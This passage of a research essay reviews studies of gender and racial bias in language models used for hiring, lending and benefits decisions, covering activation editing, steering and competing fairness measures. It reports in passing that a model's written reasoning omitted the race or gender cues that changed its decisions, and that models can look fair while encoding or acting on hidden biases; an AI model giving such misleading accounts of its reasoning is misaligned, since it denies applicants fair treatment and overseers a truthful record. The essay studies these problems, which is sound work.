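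To see how this happened, they tested two of the models and their debiased versions after every 500 steps of fine-tuning, up to 5,500 steps. Bias in the tasks grew during fine-tuning in both the original and the debiased models. The researchers traced it to two features of the training data. The texts mentioned men far more than women, with 139,575 masculine words and 55,588 feminine ones in the largest dataset. The labels could also reflect a stereotype, for example if annotators had marked "A woman is walking" as following from "A nurse is walking". In recruitment, the equivalent would be fine-tuning a debiased model on ratings from years when the firm hired few women.

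In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that biases from a model's general training carry over into its behaviour on a task. They concluded that mitigating bias before fine-tuning may not help afterwards, and that curating the fine-tuning data is more promising. But they found that general training still mattered, because simple changes to how often words occurred together in the fine-tuning data were ineffective if the model had already gone through it. A developer may therefore have to address bias from both general training and fine-tuning.

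In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) were more optimistic about debiasing a model once and then fine-tuning it for different tasks. Kaneko and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier paper's narrower evaluation, which covered one model and two datasets. They tested seven models, which makes their pessimistic result harder to dismiss, although all seven are much smaller than the models companies use today.

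Many companies no longer fine-tune at all. They write a prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads along with the application, and leave the model's weights unchanged, so it can't relearn anything from biased records. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, studied this case with four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. (They mention that Bai and colleagues have also studied prompted models, with a focus on cases where the model declines to respond.)

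The researchers used the same measure before and after prompting. The model chose which of two occupations a pronoun referred to, and they recorded how much more often it chose each occupation when the pronoun was male. They first took the model's choice from the probabilities it gave each occupation as a continuation of the text, and then asked it a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 in every model, and it stayed at 0.90 or above when they varied the worked examples in the prompt. On a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

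These are the highest correlations in the literature discussed here, but they measure something narrower. Sivakumar and colleagues correlated occupations within each model, so a high correlation means that the same jobs leaned male or female under both methods. It doesn't measure the size of the bias. In Llama 3 70B, average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a simple prompt, while the pattern across jobs stayed almost the same. The internal measure was also nearly a second version of the decision test, since it used the same sentences and the model's own predictions. The researchers make no causal claim, though they did test several prompts meant to reduce bias, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

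### An experiment that changed the association

Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, changed the association and then compared decisions with and without the change. They posed questions to a model, such as who often has trouble repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They then trained the model to minimise a weighted sum of four quantities:

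- The first falls as the stereotypical answer becomes less likely.
- The second falls as the opposite answer becomes more likely.
- The third is the squared difference between the two probabilities, so it is smallest when they are equal.
- The fourth grows as the model's predictions on neutral questions move away from those of the original model.

The squared difference is their main addition to earlier methods. Without it, Gemma-2 went from favouring the stereotypical answer to giving the opposite answer a probability of 100%, which is a new bias.

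The three models were Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 Mini, which date from 2024 and have between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers wrote out each person's record as text and fine-tuned the models on three datasets to predict employment in ACS Employment (22,835 people in Utah), income above $50,000 in Adult (48,842 people) and credit risk in German Credit (1,000 people). They measured the gap between the shares of women and men who received the positive prediction. The table gives each gap before and after the edit.

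| Model | Gap between the two answers | Employment | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.050 → 0.118 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.138 → 0.070 |

The gap between the two answers shrank by at least 85% in every model. In the income data, the gap in decisions started at more than 30 percentage points and shrank by about one point at most. The credit results changed much more, but in both directions, and that dataset is small enough that chance could account for much of the change.

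Still, the decision gap shrank in eight of the nine comparisons. If the edit had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, a result at least that good would occur about 2% of the time. Arzaghi and colleagues found the same level of significance for a measure that compares error rates. For differences in accuracy between women and men, the *p*-value was 0.089, which is not significant by the usual standard, although they write in one passage that all three measures improved significantly. The test counts only the direction of each change, so an improvement of 0.002 counts as much as one of 0.068. It also treats the nine comparisons as independent, although the three models use the same datasets.

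The training records may explain why the effects were small. In the Utah data, 51% of men and 41% of women had jobs. A perfectly accurate model would reproduce that ten-point gap, whatever it had learned about women and loans. Fine-tuning rewards accuracy on these records, so it moves the predictions towards that gap.

Changing the data as well sometimes helped a great deal. In a second set-up, the researchers left the language model unchanged after the edit and trained a separate, simple classifier on its representations. Llama's gap on the employment data fell from 0.084 to 0.071 with the edit alone, to 0.080 when they instead added a copy of each record with the gender changed, and to 0.014 when they did both. The other two models showed almost the same result. But the combination had little effect on the income data, and the large gain on the employment data disappeared when the researchers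 fine-tuned the language models themselves.

This is the best evidence here that editing associations in a general model can make its later decisions somewhat fairer. It covers only gender, treated as binary, and only benchmark records. The researchers did not use the models to decide on real applications, and they did not test ranking, which is how employers often choose whom to interview. Arzaghi and colleagues also say they did not establish that a larger internal change directly brings a larger gain in fairness. Phi-3 Mini had the smallest absolute reduction in the gap between answers, but it was the only fine-tuned model that improved on every fairness measure in all three datasets.

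### What the conflicting results have in common

The strong correlations come from experiments in which the association score closely resembled the decision. Katô and Miyao took the words for their score from the coreference test, and Orgad and colleagues probed the same texts on which they measured disparities. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same measure for both the association and the decision. Correlations were mostly weak when researchers used a general-purpose score or measured the association on unrelated text. Close resemblance did not always produce a strong correlation, as the hate speech results show.

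The findings are therefore easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. An association can influence a decision even if a standard score fails to capture it, and fine-tuning can bring a disparity back after an edit has removed the association from a general model. The modest gains that Arzaghi and colleagues found also fit this pattern, since they edited general associations about money and gender and then trained most of their models on records that contained their own disparities.

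An internal score appeals to vendors because it is cheap and seems to apply to every later use of the model. But a score that predicts one employer's decisions may not predict another's, and the only way to find out is to measure the decisions too. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that building and testing the full system may be no more work than searching for a score that happens to predict its behaviour. Even so, about a third of the 36 papers on mitigation that Orgad and Belinkov reviewed reported only internal measures. Elena's employer could do better by running the same applications through the old and new models and counting how many women and men clear the cut-off each time.

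## Editing a language model's representations to equalise its decisions

Engineers can judge an edit to a model's representations directly by counting how many women and men clear the cut-off. Recent studies apply this test to activation editing, which changes the representations while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning can overwrite an earlier round of debiasing but not an activation edit, although engineers would have to recompute the edit for the fine-tuned model. They also need access to the model's representations, which an employer using a vendor's chat model over the internet usually doesn't have.

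### From paired texts to a neutral value

Each layer of the model recalculates the numbers for Elena's CV, and the numbers it outputs are called its activations. To find where a layer encodes sex, engineers run pairs of texts through the model that differ only in the person's name and pronouns. They average the layer's activations separately for the men's and women's texts, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction *u*. This direction resembles the gender direction in word vectors, but it comes from whole texts, and each layer has its own.

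The simplest edit sets an activation's position along *u* to zero, with the same projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word vectors. An alternative sets the position to a neutral value *b*, halfway between the average for men, *m*, and the average for women, *f*:

*b* = (*m* · *u* + *f* · *u*) / 2

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Here is an invented example with two numbers per activation, where *m* = (7, 4) and *f* = (3, 1).

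- The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so *u* = (0.8, 0.6).
- The men's average lies at 8 along *u* and the women's at 3, so *b* = 5.5.
- Elena's activation is (2, 4), which lies at 1.6 + 2.4 = 4.
- Zeroing gives (2, 4) − 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.2, 1.6).
- Moving her to the neutral value gives (2, 4) + 1.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.2, 4.9).

Suppose the same CV with a man's name has the activation (6, 7), which lies at 9. Moving it to 5.5 also gives (3.2, 4.9), so the two CVs are indistinguishable at this layer. Zeroing would also make them identical, but would put them far from where either group normally lies, and a model may respond badly to activations that rarely occur. In a real model the two versions would also differ in other directions, and the edit, like linear erasure, would leave those differences in place.

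### Interview decisions before and after an edit

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried the neutral-value edit on hiring decisions. They used paired tests, which compare two applications that differ only in a signal of group, here the name and pronouns. They took 111 real IT CVs and asked each model whether to interview the candidate, yes or no. Three of the seven main models were commercial (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The other four, from the Gemma and Mistral families, have public weights, so the researchers could edit them.

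Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, from a brief legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles. When the prompt contained little else, the warnings seemed to work, with gaps in interview rates of about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and text from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in the study was 12 points.

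The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's careers page made little difference. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also found an advantage for female and Black candidates, and a penalty for disabled ones. An employer who edited a model only for race and sex would have no reason to expect the disability penalty to go away.

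Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations did not help detect the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the written reasoning never mentioned either.

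The researchers computed the directions from short invented scenarios about various kinds of decision, not from the CVs. They scaled each number by how much it normally varies, then moved the activations to the neutral value in every layer and for every piece of text. The gaps fell to less than one point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of the alumni network of a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. Deleting names from the CVs would not have removed that clue.

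The table shows two possible costs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. The acceptance rates come from the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU score | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

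Three of the models lost little ability, but Karvonen and Marks give too little attention to the acceptance rates. Correcting the racial gap alone can't explain why Gemma-3 12B accepted 13.5 points more candidates, although they attribute the changes mainly to the correction of bias. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size moves the average acceptance rate by at most six points, provided the new rate lies between the two old ones. For Elena's employer, such an edit would also in effect be an unannounced change to the cut-off, so the employer would need to check who benefits from that change as well as whether the gap has closed.

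This is still the strongest evidence that editing representations can equalise a language model's decisions, because the researchers measured the decisions themselves and did so under conditions that had defeated the warnings. It comes from one occupation, two racial groups and prompts that mostly lacked a detailed job description. The models also judged candidates one at a time and did not rank them. (Whether an employer may lawfully make such an edit is a different matter.)

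### Edits that don't carry over

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They invented applicants for university places and jobs, with names that suggested one of four racial groups. Telling the models not to discriminate was again unreliable. One instruction more than doubled Gemma's bias score in hiring, and another made it reject every applicant.

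The researchers looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions that together encode race, rather than a single direction. They trained a program to find 500 directions, out of Gemma's 2,048, such that replacing one applicant's values along them with another's would change the decision as swapping the applicants' names would. At the best layer, this worked for about 85% of the test pairs. They then edited that layer in two ways. Averaging gives every applicant the mean values within the subspace, and projection sets those values to zero.

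The bias score measures how much decisions vary across the four racial groups for each set of qualifications. It is 0 if race never changes the decision and 50 if two groups are always accepted while the other two are always rejected. Gemma's original score of 13.54 in admissions means that between 27% and 31% of the profiles got different decisions depending on the name. The table gives Gemma's acceptance rates as percentages.

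| Task and edit | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, no edit | 58.00 | 49.75 | 51.75 | 62.00 | 13.54 |
| Admissions, averaging | 59.50 | 62.75 | 61.75 | 57.50 | 5.75 |
| Hiring, no edit | 63.75 | 62.00 | 62.25 | 69.50 | 8.55 |
| Hiring, averaging | 66.00 | 67.50 | 67.25 | 66.00 | 5.31 |
| Hiring, projection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging reduced the bias score by 57.5% in admissions and 37.9% in hiring. In admissions it also reversed the gap, and white applicants went from 12 points ahead of Black applicants to 5 points behind. A bias score should not be reported alone, because a model that rejects everyone gets the best possible score of 0. This happened in the last row, where projection made Gemma reject every job applicant.

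Nguyen and Tan next tested whether a subspace learned in one setting works in another. The subspace learned from admissions reduced the bias score in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67. But when they presented admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, averaging cut acceptance rates from around 40% to 5% or less in every group. The bias score still fell, from 9.50 to 3.11, because almost everyone was rejected. In LLaMA, the edit reduced bias in admissions by 32%, failed in hiring and did not transfer usefully to any new setting.

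Karvonen and Marks also took their directions from one kind of text and used them on another, and their edit still worked. Their models were roughly four to thirteen times as large as Nguyen and Tan's, and they edited one direction per trait in every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of directions in one layer. Neither study shows which of these differences matters. An employer who changes the layout of its application form should therefore count the decisions again, even if the edit worked on the old form.

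Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, found that the right features to remove from a model can depend on the kind of bias. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of these features, only a few of which are active at a time. They chose which features to switch off in Gemma-2 9B either by attribution, which selects the features that most influence the model's answer, or by correlation, which selects those that tend to be active when a given group is present.

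In the tasks, the model paired professions with a race, a gender or a level of education. Shan and Mueller measured bias as the distance of the model's answers from an even split for race and gender, and from official US statistics for education. Removing attribution features cut racial bias by 34.2%, but made the model 2.1% less accurate at recognising the race that a name suggests. In the education task, the same method raised bias by 75.5%, while removing correlation features lowered it by 30.7%.

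The increase may have occurred because the attribution features had helped the model tell professions apart. Without them, it fell back on its most common answer and gave "Bachelor's degree" for both teachers and counsellors. Even the successful edit for race reduced bias for engineers and sheriffs but increased it for janitors and carpenters. These are word-pairing tasks, not decisions about applicants, but they show that an average improvement can hide worsening bias in particular jobs.

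An edit can also shrink the difference in a model's representations while enlarging the difference in its outputs. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend films or books to a user with a fixed history, and changed only the user's stated gender, woman or man. They scored the difference between the two lists from 0 (identical) to 1. In Qwen3-32B, removing a gender direction cut the internal difference to about an eighth, yet the difference between the film lists rose from 0.359 to 0.764. In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.400 to 0.499 for films and from 0.381 to 0.588 for books. One possible reason is that the edit made recommendations more erratic in general, which would push any two lists apart.

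*DSO* (2025) reports that existing methods perform poorly when the goal is to give each group the same chance of an outcome. It uses reinforcement learning to search for an edit that equalises the decisions directly, instead of assuming that a difference between group averages shows where to intervene.

### Equal approvals with a race signal inside

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) at the Bank of England examined the converse case, where a model's decisions are already equal. They wrote 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications with the same income, credit score, loan and county, and gave one application in each pair a name associated with white Americans and the other a name associated with Black Americans. Gemma-3 12B approved 27.27% of the first group and 27.13% of the second.

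The two decisions differed in 22 pairs. In 12 of them the model approved only the version with the white-associated name, and in 10 only the version with the Black-associated name, a split that chance easily explains (*p* = 0.83). With so few disagreements, the data rule out an overall gap of more than about one percentage point. The model's confidence, measured by how strongly it preferred "approve" to "deny", didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

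The names still affected the model's internal activations. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the activations for the white-associated application from those for its twin and averaged the result over all pairs. The length of this average difference, *μ*, grew from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as suppression rather than removal, meaning that the model keeps and even amplifies information about race but has learned not to let it affect the answer.

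The difference is about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24 of 48, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. Much of the increase between those layers may therefore reflect the activations getting larger overall. The drop at the end may also not be specific to race, because models of this type rescale their activations just before computing an answer, which shrinks every difference.

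To find out whether the signal could affect decisions, the researchers used steering, which pushes activations along a direction instead of moving them to a neutral value. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) recalls a well-known demonstration, in which turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. Tripathy and Buckmann added a multiple of the average racial difference:

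*h*′ = *h* + *αμ*

Here *h* is an application's activation and *α* sets the strength of the push, from 5 to 40 times the average difference. The test used the 32 approved applications with white-associated names from a random sample of 100 pairs. Pushing their activations towards the average for Black-associated names in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials with *α* at 40. The same change in the early or late layers had little effect.

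They then added the difference from late layers at layer 24. With the difference from layer 46, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They take this as evidence that the late signal carries information about race and isn't just accumulated noise. However, the late difference is also a longer vector, so the same value of *α* changes the representations more. A fair comparison between layers would use vectors of equal length.

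As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group. If any change of name produced the same effect, the result would have nothing to do with race. The average difference within a group was much smaller, and steering with it reversed far fewer decisions. This is good evidence that the model distinguishes the two groups of names, but weaker evidence about decisions, because multiplying a smaller difference by the same *α* changes the representations less. Steering with an unrelated direction of the same length would be a stricter control.

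The effect also depended on the direction of the push. Pushing applications with Black-associated names towards the white-associated average had little effect in Gemma-3, and pushes in either direction rarely turned a denial into an approval. If steering merely damaged the model until it denied everyone, the damage should have affected both groups, so this asymmetry counts as evidence against that explanation. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that Gemma-3 links race with creditworthiness in a way that can't be seen from equal approval rates.

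Other models complicate that conclusion. Qwen2.5 14B also made equal decisions and contained a growing racial difference, but steering it worked best on applications with Black-associated names. If the asymmetry reflected a prejudice that both models had absorbed from similar text, we would expect it to have the same direction in both. In Llama-3.1 8B, strong steering reduced the combined probability of the two permitted answers to less than half, so the model was no longer answering the question properly and the test was uninformative.

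### What a very strong push can show

A steering experiment shows that moving a model's activation along a direction can change a decision. Whether this happens in ordinary use depends on how far ordinary applications move the activation along that direction. At layer 24, the experiment added 40 times a difference that is about 1% of the activation's size, so the total push was about 40% of that size. Changing the name on an application has a far smaller effect on the activation. It therefore tests the decision at ordinary strength, and the decision stayed the same in 1,478 of 1,500 pairs.

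Ordinary applications might still move further along the direction than the average difference suggests, because a name, a college, a neighbourhood and a style of writing could all point towards the same group, and their effects might add up. Researchers could check this by measuring where many real applications lie along the direction, then steering only within that range. If decisions changed within that range, the risk would be real, and it should also appear in paired tests that use several signals at once. The concern has empirical support, because the names in Karvonen and Marks's CVs had almost no effect until the researchers added a company description.

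Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, give another reason for caution about steering. They computed a direction for expertise from sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" and their expert counterparts. In a hiring task based on the same 111 CVs, activations along this direction differed by race and gender, although hiring rates did not differ significantly. Steering along this direction changed the hiring rate in all three models they tested. In Gemma-2 2B, the rate was 24.8% with steering towards "novice", 49.6% with no steering and 74.6% with steering towards "expert".

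Steering Llama-3 8B towards "novice" cut the hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. But without any steering, the candidates Llama rejected often scored higher on expertise than those it accepted. The expertise direction could change Llama's decisions, but it did not explain how Llama normally made them. A second direction, derived from relevant and irrelevant CVs, separated accepted from rejected candidates much better. An auditor who had steered only along the first direction could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which differences matter.

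Steering can also have unintended effects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social bias in models before and after fine-tuning. The steering suppressed stereotypical answers as intended before fine-tuning, but afterwards it mainly suppressed unrelated answers. An overall bias score may not reveal this difference.

### Earlier evidence from dialect

In a well-known case, a suppressed association did reach a model's output without any steering. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave models text in either African American English or Standard American English and asked them to complete sentences such as "A person who says this tends to be". In other prompts, they named the race outright. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models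 described Black people fairly positively when the prompt mentioned race, but judged speakers of African American English negatively. The contrast was especially large in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4.

An auditor who asked these models about race would have seen an improvement, but one who submitted texts in the dialect would not have. A paired test can therefore miss a bias if it uses the wrong signal of group membership. Both auditors would have been testing outputs, so the case doesn't show that anyone has to look inside the model.

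Later work broadly confirms the prejudice but differs on when it appears. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias against the dialect was larger when models rated both tweets together than when they rated each alone, which is worrying for employers who ask a model to compare candidates. Naming the dialect made the bias larger still, contrary to the earlier finding that models show less bias when the group is explicit.

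Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give both tweets in a pair the same ratings. This reduced the disparity for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but the reduction did not hold consistently when they compared tweets side by side. Changing how the question was asked brought back some of the disparity, as the company descriptions did in the hiring study.

### Whether equal decisions are enough

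Some would argue that an auditor should stop at the decisions, because an internal association that never affects them does Elena no harm. A language model that can read a CV will almost inevitably encode the sex or race that a name suggests, so nearly every model would fail a rule against encoding either, including models whose decisions are equal. Such a rule could also do harm. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) warns that suppressing sensitive concepts can make a model worse at recognising bias, and Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that some uses of demographic information may be legitimate.

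Tripathy and Buckmann nevertheless want auditors to test the unused demographic signal too, mainly because a signal the model only suppresses may become active again when conditions change. They found that Gemma-3's equal treatment was fragile under changed prompts and further training. They suggest regulators could require vendors to show that adding a demographic difference to the activations does not systematically change decisions. Fuentes and Mueller likewise consider output tests necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

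Some systems also use a model's representations without asking it for an answer. Recruitment software, for instance, might search for CVs whose representations resemble those of successful employees. Suppression at the last stage would then offer no protection, because the software works directly with the representations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) makes this argument about models that process images. Several of them encoded a florist or nurse of unclear gender as female but labelled the person male when forced to choose.

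For that kind of system, there is a strong case for testing the representations, because they produce the decision. For a model that answers yes or no, the case depends on whether an internal signal predicts which models will later treat groups unequally, and there is little evidence that it does. Karvonen and Marks found a suggestive correlation between race- and gender-related features and later bias. They drew no strong conclusion, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which warnings would fail gave inconsistent results. Lu and colleagues found that the internal difference for a given user was only weakly correlated with the difference in that user's recommendations, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.22 depending on the trait and the dataset.

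An internal test is therefore more useful for deciding where to test further than for deciding whether a model passes. If Elena's employer learned that its model carried a strong signal of sex, it should run more paired tests that use different job descriptions, put several clues to sex in the same CV, and compare candidates side by side as well as singly. A disparity in any of these tests would justify editing or replacing the model. If none appeared, the signal alone would not show that the model treats women unfairly, but the employer would have good reason to repeat the tests whenever it changed the prompt or the vendor updated the model.

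## Which disparity in decisions has to shrink

An employer that tests its software by checking what share of women and what share of men clear the cut-off is comparing selection rates. Other measures of disparity also depend on whether the decisions were right, and a change that closes one gap can leave another as wide as before. Anyone who promises to reduce disparity therefore has to say which measure they mean, preferably before making the change.

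### Several measures from one set of decisions

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims for investigation. Groups A and B each submit 1,000 claims, and the office later checks every claim, flagged or not, to find out which were wrong. It can then compare the decisions with the true answers in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | A: flagged | A: not flagged | B: flagged | B: not flagged |
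|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is wrong | 300 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Claim is correct | 200 | 300 | 80 | 720 |

The base rate, or share of claims that are wrong, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The other measures come from the same eight numbers.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all claims that get the favourable decision (here, no flag) | 500/1,000 = 50% | 800/1,000 = 80% |
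| Recall | Share of wrong claims that the model flags | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | Share of correct claims that the model flags | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of flagged claims that are wrong | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged claims that are correct | 200/500 = 40% | 80/200 = 40% |

The selection-rate gap is 30 percentage points. The impact ratio is 50/80 = 0.625, well below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for adverse impact. The false discovery rates are equal, so the office could truthfully say that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, even though an honest claimant in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as an honest claimant in group B.

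A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. If we treat "flagged" and "not flagged" as two scores, the model meets this condition for flagged claims, 60% of which are wrong in both groups. It doesn't meet it for unflagged claims, because 40% of them are wrong in group A and only 10% in group B.

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label had the same precision for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this equal precision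 largely explains the disparity ProPublica found.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In a group of *n* people with base rate *p*, the model correctly flags *np* × recall of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken flags by the *n*(1 − *p*) people whom the model should have left alone gives Chouldechova's formula:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

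For the benefits office, the results match the table:

- Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40
- Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.10

Precision and recall are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates. In the COMPAS data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and recall, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher because recall was also higher for Black defendants.

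Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required calibration within each group. They also required both groups to have the same average score among people with the outcome (call it *x*) and among people without it (*y*). Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so with base rates of 50% and 20%:

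0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5

0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.2

Because the base rates differ, the only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, a score that predicts perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and imperfect scores could satisfy them too.

Equal selection rates are also part of the conflict. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) compare three conditions: equal selection rates at every cut-off, equal error rates at every cut-off, and scores that mean the same in both groups. When base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can meet any two of them. They also prove that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify fairness, because whenever the groups' data differ, some further criterion will detect the difference. An auditor needn't accept that every difference in the data is potential unfairness, but the result is a good reason to treat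 a passed checklist as evidence only about the items on it.

### What the theorem leaves open

One gap can narrow without another widening. If the office improves its model until precision and recall are 80% in both groups, the false positive rates fall to 20% and 5%. The gap between them narrows from 30 points to 15, while precision and recall remain equal across the groups.

The conflict is also mild when base rates are close. With base rates of 25% and 20%, and precision and recall back at 60%, the false positive rates would be 13.3% and 10%. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality and may accept a difference of 2, 5 or 10 points, depending on the use. In analysis and in experiments on five real datasets, they found that small tolerances allow many models to satisfy three supposedly incompatible conditions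 at once, even when base rates differ moderately. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that near-equality on all their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, not tolerances as large as 5 points.

An auditor can also apply one condition to a system's scores and another to its decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibrated scores and equal error rates across groups in the yes-or-no decisions based on them. When the groups' base rates differ, equal error rates mean that the precision of those decisions has to differ too.

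The choice of measure should depend on whom a mistake harms. For people under investigation, the false positive rate matters most, because each false positive means an innocent person has to answer questions. Amsterdam faced this choice with a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Officials who act on a model's scores need them to be calibrated, since otherwise they have a reason to treat the same score differently in different groups. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

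Selection rates also dominate in hiring because employers never learn how well the applicants they rejected would have done the job, so they can't calculate their error rates among those applicants. Where records of outcomes exist, they may be biased. For instance, a court that measures reoffending by new arrests will record a higher base rate for a group that the police watch more closely.

### Paired tests and group comparisons

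All the measures above compare groups of real people, who differ in many ways. A paired test changes only the name, so a model can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

Suppose Elena's employer uses a model that rejects everyone with a career break and passes 10% of the other applicants. Changing Elena's name to a man's makes no difference, so the model passes a paired test. But if 30% of women and 10% of men have had a break, the model passes 7% of women and 9% of men, an impact ratio of 0.78. The group comparison reveals a disparity but can't show whether the rule behind it is justified. If career breaks have no bearing on the job, the employer should drop the rule. If the gap came from requiring a licence the job legally requires, the employer would need a different remedy, perhaps changing where it advertises.

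Failing a paired test shows only that changing the name on an otherwise identical record changed the decision. This can happen without any disparity between groups. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that changing the name on a CV changed models' scores in no consistent direction, so a test for disparate impact would not detect the effect. The paper treats such arbitrary exclusion as harmful whichever group it favours.

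*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of test on the same 801 applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. In the group comparison, GPT-3.5 rated each applicant from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than white applicants. When a 4 was enough, white applicants had the higher rate, and at 3 the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, but they show how the cut-off can determine which group appears disadvantaged.

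For the paired test, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Most of the eight models they tested rated women moderately above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately above white ones. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues barely changed the impact ratios. The researchers recommend paired tests but warn that a model that ignores names would pass one, and that this would give only "limited assurances" because the model could still infer race or sex from the rest of the application.

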